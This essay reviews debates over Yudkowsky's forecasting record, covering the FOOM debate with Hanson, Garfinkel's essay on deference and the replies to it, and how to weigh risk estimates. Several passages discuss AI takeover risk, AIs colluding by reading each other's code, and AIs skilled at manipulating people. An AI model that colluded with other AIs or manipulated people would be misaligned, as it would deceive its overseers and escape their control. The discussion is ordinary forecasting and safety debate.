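Yudkowsky and Hanson began their debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and continued it in person in June 2011. MIRI collected the texts in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to an AI suddenly becoming far more intelligent than anything else.

Yudkowsky imagined that a small team of programmers would find some deep new insights and, in their basement, create an AI that could rewrite itself. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together. He thought the first such minds were slightly more likely to be "ems", scanned human brains running on computers, than hand-written programs.

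*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong essay, goes through the book and compares how much later events would have surprised each man's followers. The table below applies the same test, with evidence updated to October 2026.

| Component | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What had happened | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | AI races past humans in weeks or hours | The whole economy speeds up together | Fast progress, but no such leap | Unresolved |
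| Locality | One small team pulls ahead, and its advances stay with it | Advances spread between projects | Advances spread, and the leading projects became huge | Hanson |
| Compute | A desktop computer might be enough | Progress needs ever more hardware | Developers used vastly more hardware | Hanson |
| Generality | A good design works in many fields and needs little human knowledge | AI needs a great deal of knowledge and many separate tools | One kind of network works in many fields after learning from human writing | Each was partly right |

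Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. This overstates Yudkowsky's view. The figure came from Hanson, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the period after an AI has nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that a hundredfold to millionfold improvement would follow before nanotechnology arrived. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote and correctly says that the prediction remains extreme even with a lower number.

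Yudkowsky and Hanson may also have disagreed less about abruptness than people assume. Christiano, commenting under Garfinkel's essay, said that neither had been concrete about it in the debate. He thought a 1998 essay by Hanson implied a good chance that the economy would double in eight years, then four, then two, but also left room for a fairly sudden jump to an economy that doubles every month.

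Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more clearly about what would cause the acceleration. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from a superhuman one. Hanson thought useful tools mostly came from thousands of small improvements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. Gwern sides with Yudkowsky, because the basic design of a modern network fits in a few dozen lines of code. These observations are compatible, since a system built on a few basic principles can still need many small improvements to work well.

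Yudkowsky expected AI progress to be local, meaning that each AI's advances would stay with it. One reason was that the AI projects of 2008 had completely different designs, so they could not easily exchange knowledge or improvements. He thought sharing would be hard even for two AIs with the same design, because each would form its own concepts and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on one. He cited steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail as forms that died out.

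Hanson was right about this. Most of the field settled on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, text and images alike, and developers routinely build new systems on top of networks that other people have trained. They can sometimes combine two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them, and the result still produces sensible pictures. Yudkowsky also expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, at least until they were very sophisticated, but so far it hasn't.

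In 2008 Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He had held a similar view in the email of January 2001, where he argued that brains need a huge number of cells working at once because each one is slow, firing about 200 times a second. He said a spreadsheet would also need massive parallel hardware if its processor were that slow. He reasoned that a fast computer could do the same steps one after another, so he cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

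Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This is a good description of what happened next. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, owed more to running a big network on graphics chips than to any new algorithm. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used to train leading systems then doubled every six months until 2020, which works out to growth of about 65,000 times (2 to the 16th power) in eight years.

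Yudkowsky's defence is that he was talking about what is possible. He told Ngo in 2021 that recent results had depended on huge computing power because of researchers' "cognitive limitations", not because of a basic fact about computer science. Nothing that has happened rules out somebody writing a brilliant program that runs on an old desktop. He had also allowed in the debate that a large agency might build the first advanced AI on enormous amounts of hardware. But he said he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, and anybody who planned around that in 2008 would have looked for the leading projects in the wrong place.

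Garfinkel also thinks the arguments for this position were weak even at the time. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepts that about 10 million lines of code might therefore be enough to produce a system as capable as a person, but he says this doesn't show that the system would need little computing power, since a short program can still require a lot of computation.

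Yudkowsky thought that an AI which could do biology research as well as people could also learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that was humanlike in only one field to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Hanson put more faith in accumulated human knowledge. He said that if you gave some people slightly better brains and left them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because of everything our society has built up.

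Language models fit part of each view. They handle a very wide range of subjects with one design, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, but only after training on a large share of everything people have written, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go without studying any human games, as evidence that human knowledge matters little. Hanson called this very small evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to be able to improve quickly without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a much more complicated game, needed human games to get started.

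### "Far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer"

Yudkowsky told Ngo, much as he told Christiano, that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". By his account, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, and Yudkowsky had replied that humans design cars without a part of the brain for car design. He said GPT-3 then turned out to have a simpler design, and to work in more fields, than even he had argued for.

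*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that searching the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up this argument. The closest passages were about how broad a human-level AI's abilities would be, which has little bearing on whether its design would be simple. Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere, or it may be a natural extension of what he did say. Either way, the debate doesn't contain a clear prediction to credit him with.

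Yudkowsky is probably right that the design of language models is simpler than he once expected. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he denied that building a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", but GPT-3 looks much like that. The whole debate is hard to put on one axis, though, because the design turned out even simpler than Yudkowsky expected, while hardware mattered in the way Hanson expected.

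Gwern said he was amazed that anyone could look at ten years of deep learning and think Hanson had been strongly vindicated. Christiano again sided with Hanson on continuity and locality, but not on timelines. (Habryka had at first cited Christiano as disagreeing with Hanson, but corrected this when Christiano objected.) *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did a little better overall. It credits Yudkowsky for doubting Cyc, which Hanson admired, and for expecting AI before brain emulations, though the second counts for less because both men said they were very unsure about timing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

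Readers disagreed about the result. One, who had only skimmed *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, suspected that it interprets Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Another said that if people still seriously dispute a prediction after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". That complaint is fair about "a few insights", but it seems too harsh on the claims about hardware and sharing, where most readers can see who did better.

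### The arguments about AI risk

The fourth case in Garfinkel's essay concerns the arguments for AI risk that Yudkowsky had developed by the early 2010s. Yudkowsky recalls that he then put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments had too many gaps to justify such a high number, particularly because they relied on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers had since come to doubt. He also thought Yudkowsky's public writing made the arguments sound nearly decisive.

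Habryka denied that they relied on it. He said it hardly mattered whether AI took one week or four years to leave humans far behind. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky's 2016 summary of the case for AI risk lists rapid gains in capability as a premise, and that the titles of several classic papers contain the words "intelligence explosion". Habryka then agreed that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years was a core premise. By then, they mostly disagreed about how quick a takeoff had to be to count as fast.

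The 50% estimate had no date, so the world's survival so far does not make it a failed forecast. Garfinkel objects to the reasoning behind it. In reflections he posted after the discussion, he made the same objection about the Hanson debate, where his main claim was that high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the 2000s because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. Another commenter disagreed, and thought that the power of general intelligence in human history and the obvious flaws in human thinking justified high confidence even then.

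The fifth and weakest of the six cases is Yudkowsky's use in 2016 of coherence arguments, such as the money pump. Garfinkel thought that critics such as Shah and Ngo had shown that these arguments imply little about how AI systems will behave. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had never claimed the mathematical theorem was enough by itself. Garfinkel later said he had missed a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky, and that with more thought he might remove the example.

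In the sixth, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky tends to write as though he has an excellent forecasting record, without discussing his misses. Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel remembered these pieces as mostly explaining why it took him so long to worry about misaligned AI. Habryka found a passage, which he admitted was obscure, about the early dates for AI and nanotechnology. He read it as saying that Yudkowsky had been badly wrong, and hadn't yet known about cognitive biases or the value of spreading probability over many outcomes. Garfinkel had asked for something more specific, such as what the nanotechnology forecast had taught Yudkowsky about predicting extinction from AI.

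### Whether the list is fair

Habryka compared citing the nanotechnology passage to digging up somebody's high-school essays. He thought Yudkowsky had first written it in 1996, aged about 17. Habryka said that at a similar age he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He argued that people can only criticise Yudkowsky's early opinions because Yudkowsky was virtuous enough to write them down.

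Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice, and he didn't accept the comparison with other teenagers. Most teenagers pick up such opinions from others and do nothing about them, whereas Yudkowsky reached his own conclusion, founded an organisation and spent years of his career on it. One commenter thought this counted in Yudkowsky's favour, since it is better to act on an alarming belief than to hold it idly. Acting on the belief reflects well on his character, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate.

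Yudkowsky has also retracted his early work. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who shares his name. Some commenters called this irrelevant because disowning a failed prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. One added that if it did, everyone else could do the same. Habryka replied that we would trust Yudkowsky less if he had said he was just unlucky and would make the same forecast again.

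Both sides have a point, but the retraction covers only the nanotechnology essay and the email about 2008. It doesn't cover the 2005 text about building AI with a few brilliant programmers, from when Yudkowsky was about 25, or the debate with Hanson. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was still asking for money to create a self-improving AI. The belief that a small team with modest hardware could create one appears in the retracted email and again in the 2008 debate. By then, however, Yudkowsky had given up his early confidence about dates. He told Hanson, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

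As Garfinkel pointed out, predictions about transformative technology usually take decades to come true or fail, so the ones that people can grade without much argument tend to come from the forecaster's youth.

The way the examples were selected is a more serious problem than their age. Garfinkel had described them as "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would give a better impression. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky already had a high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. In his later reflections, he called it a significant oversight not to have explained how he found the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, which left him with the impression that some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he wrote the essay,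 he used the examples that immediately came to mind. He then realised that he could not defend them as the main belief of each stage, so he dropped that claim and added warnings.

Garfinkel nevertheless repeated in the reflections that the essay gave evidence from each stage. Habryka correctly objected that the two clear failures came from the same early stage. Habryka was also confident he could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism, a movement many of Garfinkel's readers belonged to. Ngo argued that people without a mixed record have mostly avoided making big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground.

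*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* avoids some of this selection bias by searching a single long document for every prediction that later events could test, though its author doesn't claim to have found them all. Yudkowsky does somewhat worse than Hanson but wins on several points. This result is a better guide to his forecasting in that period than two failures picked from memory.

Gwern thought the most important omission was that Yudkowsky had been almost alone in taking AI risk seriously. He said Yudkowsky started in the 1990s, when many people assumed that any intelligent machine would automatically share human values, and that the organisations now studying the problem would not exist without him.

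But the early texts don't support a date that early. *The Plan to Singularity* presents AI as the rescue from the threat of nanotechnology. Another commenter found a message that Nick Bostrom sent to Yudkowsky on a futurist mailing list on 6 December 1998. Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied with what is now a basic idea in the case for AI risk, that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally.

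## How much weight to give his risk estimates

Garfinkel collected Yudkowsky's old forecasts because he thought too many people were adopting Yudkowsky's current one. Earlier in 2022, Yudkowsky had posted an essay on LessWrong, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he treated extinction by AI as a near certainty. It contained no substantial new arguments (he published a list of those later), yet it alarmed a lot of readers. Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. He took the reaction as a sign that Yudkowsky's beliefs influenced people independently of his reasons for them.

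### From old forecasts to present weight

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel first accepts that deference is often sensible. If someone you respect has studied a danger for years and thinks the risk is very high, their view deserves some weight, especially if you are new to the subject. Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and he and Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the arguments.

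Garfinkel then argued that people's past forecasts are evidence about how far to trust their present ones. He thought Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views too confidently. He was particularly struck by how closely Yudkowsky's forecast of doom from AI resembled his old one about nanotechnology. He concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on it.

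This doesn't quite follow. A mixed record is a reason to give Yudkowsky less weight than an excellent one would justify, but his long experience is a reason to give him more weight than average. Garfinkel did not show that these cancel out. He acknowledged this in his later reflections, calling the essay's central claim "importantly under-supported". He thought he should have either defended it properly or presented the essay as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

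The comparison also became more demanding. Ngo quoted Garfinkel as comparing Yudkowsky to anyone who "seems smart" and has spent "a reasonable amount of time" on AI risk, a group that would include many graduate students. The essay now requires a large amount of time. In the reflections, Garfinkel instead mentions established alignment researchers and typical members of an Open Philanthropy team that investigated such questions.

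It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that Yudkowsky's estimate shouldn't get nearly all the weight. Garfinkel had come across the idea that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person capable of thinking clearly about alignment, and anyone who believes this will defer to his estimate almost entirely. A few confident predictions that turned out wrong are enough to show that this is too much deference, even if they can't show how much is right.

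### What Garfinkel feared

Garfinkel thought deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimate would do harm if it was too high. People who are convinced that AI will kill everyone may neglect other dangers, including other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and may become anxious and isolated. Outsiders may see the whole community as irrational, cultish or even threatening, which makes it harder to recruit people to work on the problem. He later added that there was a small chance somebody would do something drastic and very harmful because they thought the end was near.

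He worried most about newcomers, who tend to defer to well-known people and may not know how widely opinions vary. A newcomer may also hear the same estimate from three friends and find their agreement convincing, even though all three got it from Yudkowsky.

These harms explain why the size of the estimate matters, but they aren't evidence that it is too high. If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who persuades people to relax may do far more damage than he does. Garfinkel recognised this, and said that nothing in his essay implied people shouldn't be frightened. He mostly did not address the arguments for AI risk, and put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, which he called "in some sense, still extremely high". He also did not claim to have a better forecasting record than Yudkowsky.

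Yudkowsky didn't have time to check the essay before it appeared. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky wasn't asking anyone to defer to him. Yudkowsky had spent a huge amount of time setting out his views so that people could judge them on their merits, and he had often warned against too much deference. So he could reply that his record hardly matters to someone who has worked through the arguments. That is true, but most people will never work through them, so they have to decide whom to defer to.

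### Originality and accuracy

Ngo agreed that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident, but he thought it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserved no extra deference. He argued that there are so many possible ideas about AI that deference is mainly useful for choosing which to take seriously, not for getting exact probabilities. He thought Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the very few people who produce important new ideas. In his view, this is easy to miss in hindsight, because once the arguments are familiar we forget how badly most of us would have done at inventing them.

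Garfinkel replied that he was disputing whether people should give Yudkowsky's probabilities more weight than those of other researchers in the field, such as Ngo, not whether Yudkowsky was original. He said almost everybody in their community already took AI risk seriously, but they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

In his reflections, Garfinkel gave the example of Hugh Everett, who developed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in the 1950s, when other physicists dismissed it. If Everett were still alive, he wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have had longer to think about a theory, but they may be attached to it, and they may have been early because they believed it before the evidence justified it. We also know less about how readily pioneers change their minds than about people who started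 out as sceptics. Karnofsky, for instance, publicly dismissed AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of what he had got wrong. Garfinkel still thought pioneers should get somewhat more deference, other things being equal.

Garfinkel was right on the narrow question of how much weight to give Yudkowsky's probability estimates. A geologist who discovers that a mountain is a volcano has done something important, but may be no better than other geologists at judging whether it has a 5% or a 50% chance of erupting this century.

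Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he found this more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. The shift would be impressive if many people had examined the arguments separately and most had come to agree, but it adds little to Yudkowsky's own opinion if most agreed because they admired him. Garfinkel suspected that admiration explained a good deal of it.

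Another commenter asked who else had been discussing human-level AI for over twenty years with a similarly good record. This is a fair reply to people who expect a perfect record from Yudkowsky. But most of the researchers who now offer rival estimates entered the field much later and left no forecasts from the 1990s, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

### An average of five estimates

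An outsider's risk estimate can depend heavily on how much weight each person's view gets. Suppose five people have thought hard about AI risk, and one gives a 95% chance of catastrophe while the other four give 10% each. An outsider who trusts them equally can average their estimates to get 27%.

Ngo advised adjusting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving the adjusted worldview significant weight. One way to adjust is to halve the log-odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.94. Half of that is 1.47, which corresponds to odds of about 4.36 to 1, or 81.3%. If the outsider now counts this person three times, the average is (3 × 81.3% + 4 × 10%)/7, or 41%.

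| First person's estimate | Average if counted once | Average if counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as stated | 27% | 46% |
| 81%, after halving the log-odds | 24% | 41% |

Halving the log-odds to correct for overconfidence lowers the average by about 3 points if the outsider counts the first person once, and by about 6 if they count that person three times. Counting that person three times raises the average by 16 to 19 points, so it accounts for the entire increase from 27% to 41%.

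The outsider would have a good reason to triple the first person's weight if that person's past probabilities had been about as informative as those of three other people together. Originality and years of study might make this more likely, but they don't establish it. The size of the correction is just as arbitrary. If the first person had made a hundred forecasts at 95% and 81 had come true, the outsider would know roughly how much to correct, but Yudkowsky has recorded far fewer forecasts than that.

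Extreme confidence makes little difference to a plain average. If the first person said 99.99% instead of 95%, the average would rise only from 27% to 28%. Some forecasters average the log-odds instead, which gives 24% if the first person says 95% but 52% if they say 99.99%. Halving the first person's log-odds would lower that 52% to 30%. So people who average log-odds have much more reason to worry about overconfidence.

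The estimates may not be independent either. Ngo said that some people report what their own reasoning implies, while others report a figure that already takes everyone else's opinion into account. Suppose the four cautious people each privately think the risk is 1%, but move a tenth of the way towards 95% out of respect for the first person, so each says about 10%. An outsider who averages these answers with the 95% gets about 27%, while the average of the five private estimates is about 20%, because the outsider counts the first person's opinion more than once.

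Ngo was more concerned that readers would reward people for sounding sensible. People who defer to everyone else tend to sound more sensible than people who say what they think, who come across as overconfident. Readers could then end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and lose the few who were thinking for themselves.

### Whether the number changes what people do

Ngo doubted that most decisions were very sensitive to Yudkowsky's exact probabilities. He argued that even if Yudkowsky's biggest claims were only half as likely as Yudkowsky thought, the difference would be negligible beside the other uncertainties in funding a field like alignment. Shah thought this might be true for researchers looking for new ideas. But he said that people who have to make decisions now need the numbers, for instance to decide whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money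 to AI.

Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is worth much less if AI will wipe out humanity anyway. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the risk from AI at about 99.99%, although Shah became less sure of this figure when another commenter doubted it. At 99.99%, preventing the pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. Shah himself put the risk below 50%, so by his estimate prevention kept more than half its value.

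In the example with five people, the pandemic work keeps 5% of its value if the risk is 95%, and 90% if the risk is 10%. For someone who adopts one person's estimate, the remaining value therefore varies 18-fold depending on whom they choose. But the work keeps 73% of its value if the risk is 27%, and 59% if it is 41%, a difference that would seldom reverse a decision. Ngo is right that the exact weights often matter little to people who average several opinions, as is Shah about people who adopt Yudkowsky's number outright, the group Garfinkel was worried about.

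Ngo thought people should work out what each coherent worldview recommends, then divide their resources among the recommendations according to how much they trust each worldview, instead of averaging probabilities. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview about 15 or 20%. He argued that the exact share wouldn't matter much, because supporters of different worldviews could trade. They could give up influence over decisions they thought unimportant in return for more influence over those they cared about.

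Shah replied that acting on any worldview takes money and time, and trading between worldviews doesn't create more of either. Raising Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 20% would double what people spend on his recommendations. This seems correct, so people who use Ngo's method still have to decide how much weight Yudkowsky deserves.

The method does change what evidence should determine the weight, because someone can forecast well and still give useless advice. Ngo imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who foresees that computing power will drive AI but thinks nobody can influence the future. Funding this person's policies would be pointless. Ngo would rather ask how well people's past recommendations would have worked. He said Yudkowsky's main impact was to get people working on alignment much earlier, and assumed Shah would agree this was good.

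Shah liked Ngo's standard in principle, but he thought it was extremely hard to apply fairly, partly because of how particular people come to our attention. There are many more stated beliefs to check than past policies. It also isn't obvious that Yudkowsky does well by this standard, since in 1999 he recommended that people build a superintelligence as quickly as possible.

Ngo found it ironic that deciding how much to defer to Yudkowsky seemed to require a theory of how ideal reasoners cooperate, because the person Ngo trusted most on that subject was probably Yudkowsky.

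### Christiano on confidence

Ngo advised people to read a new essay by Christiano instead of Garfinkel's, and Garfinkel agreed that Christiano's was more useful overall. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano responds to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", where Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. Christiano agrees with much of it, which Ngo counted in Yudkowsky's favour, but says that Yudkowsky raises good considerations and then makes "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

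One of Christiano's examples is Yudkowsky's idea that AIs will cooperate by reading each other's code. Christiano thinks the first AIs to cooperate will be too messy for this and will have to judge each other by their behaviour, much as people do. He saw the example as part of a pattern in which Yudkowsky identifies something that will matter in the long run, then asserts without evidence that it will matter soon. If Yudkowsky's predictions apply only from some later point, nothing that has happened so far can conflict with them. Christiano thought this made Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess", and he thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated that record in hindsight.

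Some of the disagreements between Yudkowsky and Christiano should be easier to check. Yudkowsky seems to expect that any AI able to do decisive research will also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano thinks AIs could easily become superhuman at research first, because developers will train them mainly for research and give them tools designed for it. Researchers could compare the two abilities in the same models, long before either becomes dangerous.

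Christiano then asks what could justify Yudkowsky's confidence. Perhaps the last twenty years have given Yudkowsky a lot of evidence for his intuitions. If so, those intuitions should help him make systematically better predictions than people who don't share them. If he wouldn't do better on any subject, we should doubt that he gained so much evidence. Or perhaps his intuitions come from working through arguments, as a mathematician may sense that a theorem is true after years of proving similar ones. But two mathematicians with opposite intuitions about a theorem settle the matter by looking for a proof, so Yudkowsky would need to write out his arguments carefully and answer legitimate objections.

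This is a stronger case against deference than Garfinkel's because it doesn't depend on a selection of old mistakes. Yudkowsky could reply that he has mostly learned why proposals for safe AI fail, which wouldn't help him forecast revenue or benchmark scores. That is plausible, but that knowledge should help him predict which alignment experiments will go wrong, and how.

Yudkowsky had also suggested that nobody else could have written his list, and that this showed other people were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano disagreed, saying that a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, covered at least ten difficulties that were as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of these were also on Yudkowsky's list, and Christiano thought the others were, if anything, more important. If he is right, people can also learn about the obstacles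 to alignment from researchers other than Yudkowsky.

Informed disagreement is a reason to be less certain. In another discussion, one commenter defended 99% confidence in doom by saying that he was more than 99% sure of many things. Another replied that he was too, but he couldn't think of any such belief that several people like Christiano thought was probably false.

### Christiano's request to Soares

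Christiano also asked for predictions in a 2022 reply to Soares, who shares most of Yudkowsky's views on AI. Soares had defended the importance of recursive self-improvement and complained about critics who gloat that a theory has failed without first asking its supporters what they predict. He had also said that people were always welcome to ask for his predictions in advance, so Christiano asked what Soares and Yudkowsky expected over the next five years.

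He offered several forecasts of his own:

- AIs that help with AI research will do it much as people do, by writing programs and trying things out.
- By the time AI has made AI research twice as fast, similar technology will be worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. His middle estimate was about $1 trillion.
- The most powerful systems will come from large labs that spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.
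- New ideas for using very large models might cut the computing power required by a factor of 2 or maybe 10, but not 100.

Christiano said that if Soares and Yudkowsky agreed with all of his forecasts, they shouldn't cite anything from those five years as evidence for their view over his.

Soares replied that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds in the past, and apologised. He still expected sudden changes like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. But he found it hard to make open-ended forecasts about the near future because his expectations were spread over many outcomes, and he accepted that anyone with sharper expectations could outscore him. He preferred that a researcher train a system on some task relevant to alignment, describe the setup, and ask him how he thought the system had performed.

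This offer is practical because the researcher already has the result, so nobody needs to wait five years, and the questions are about alignment, the subject Yudkowsky and Soares claim to understand best. The evidence could build up quickly. Suppose that on each of 20 such questions, Soares gave 70% to the correct answer and a more optimistic researcher gave it 60%. The Bayes factor would be about 22 in Soares's favour, compared with 2 for the Olympiad bet. The experiments would still be on systems too weak to take over, so an optimist could accept the score but doubt that Soares's skill at prediction extends to stronger systems.
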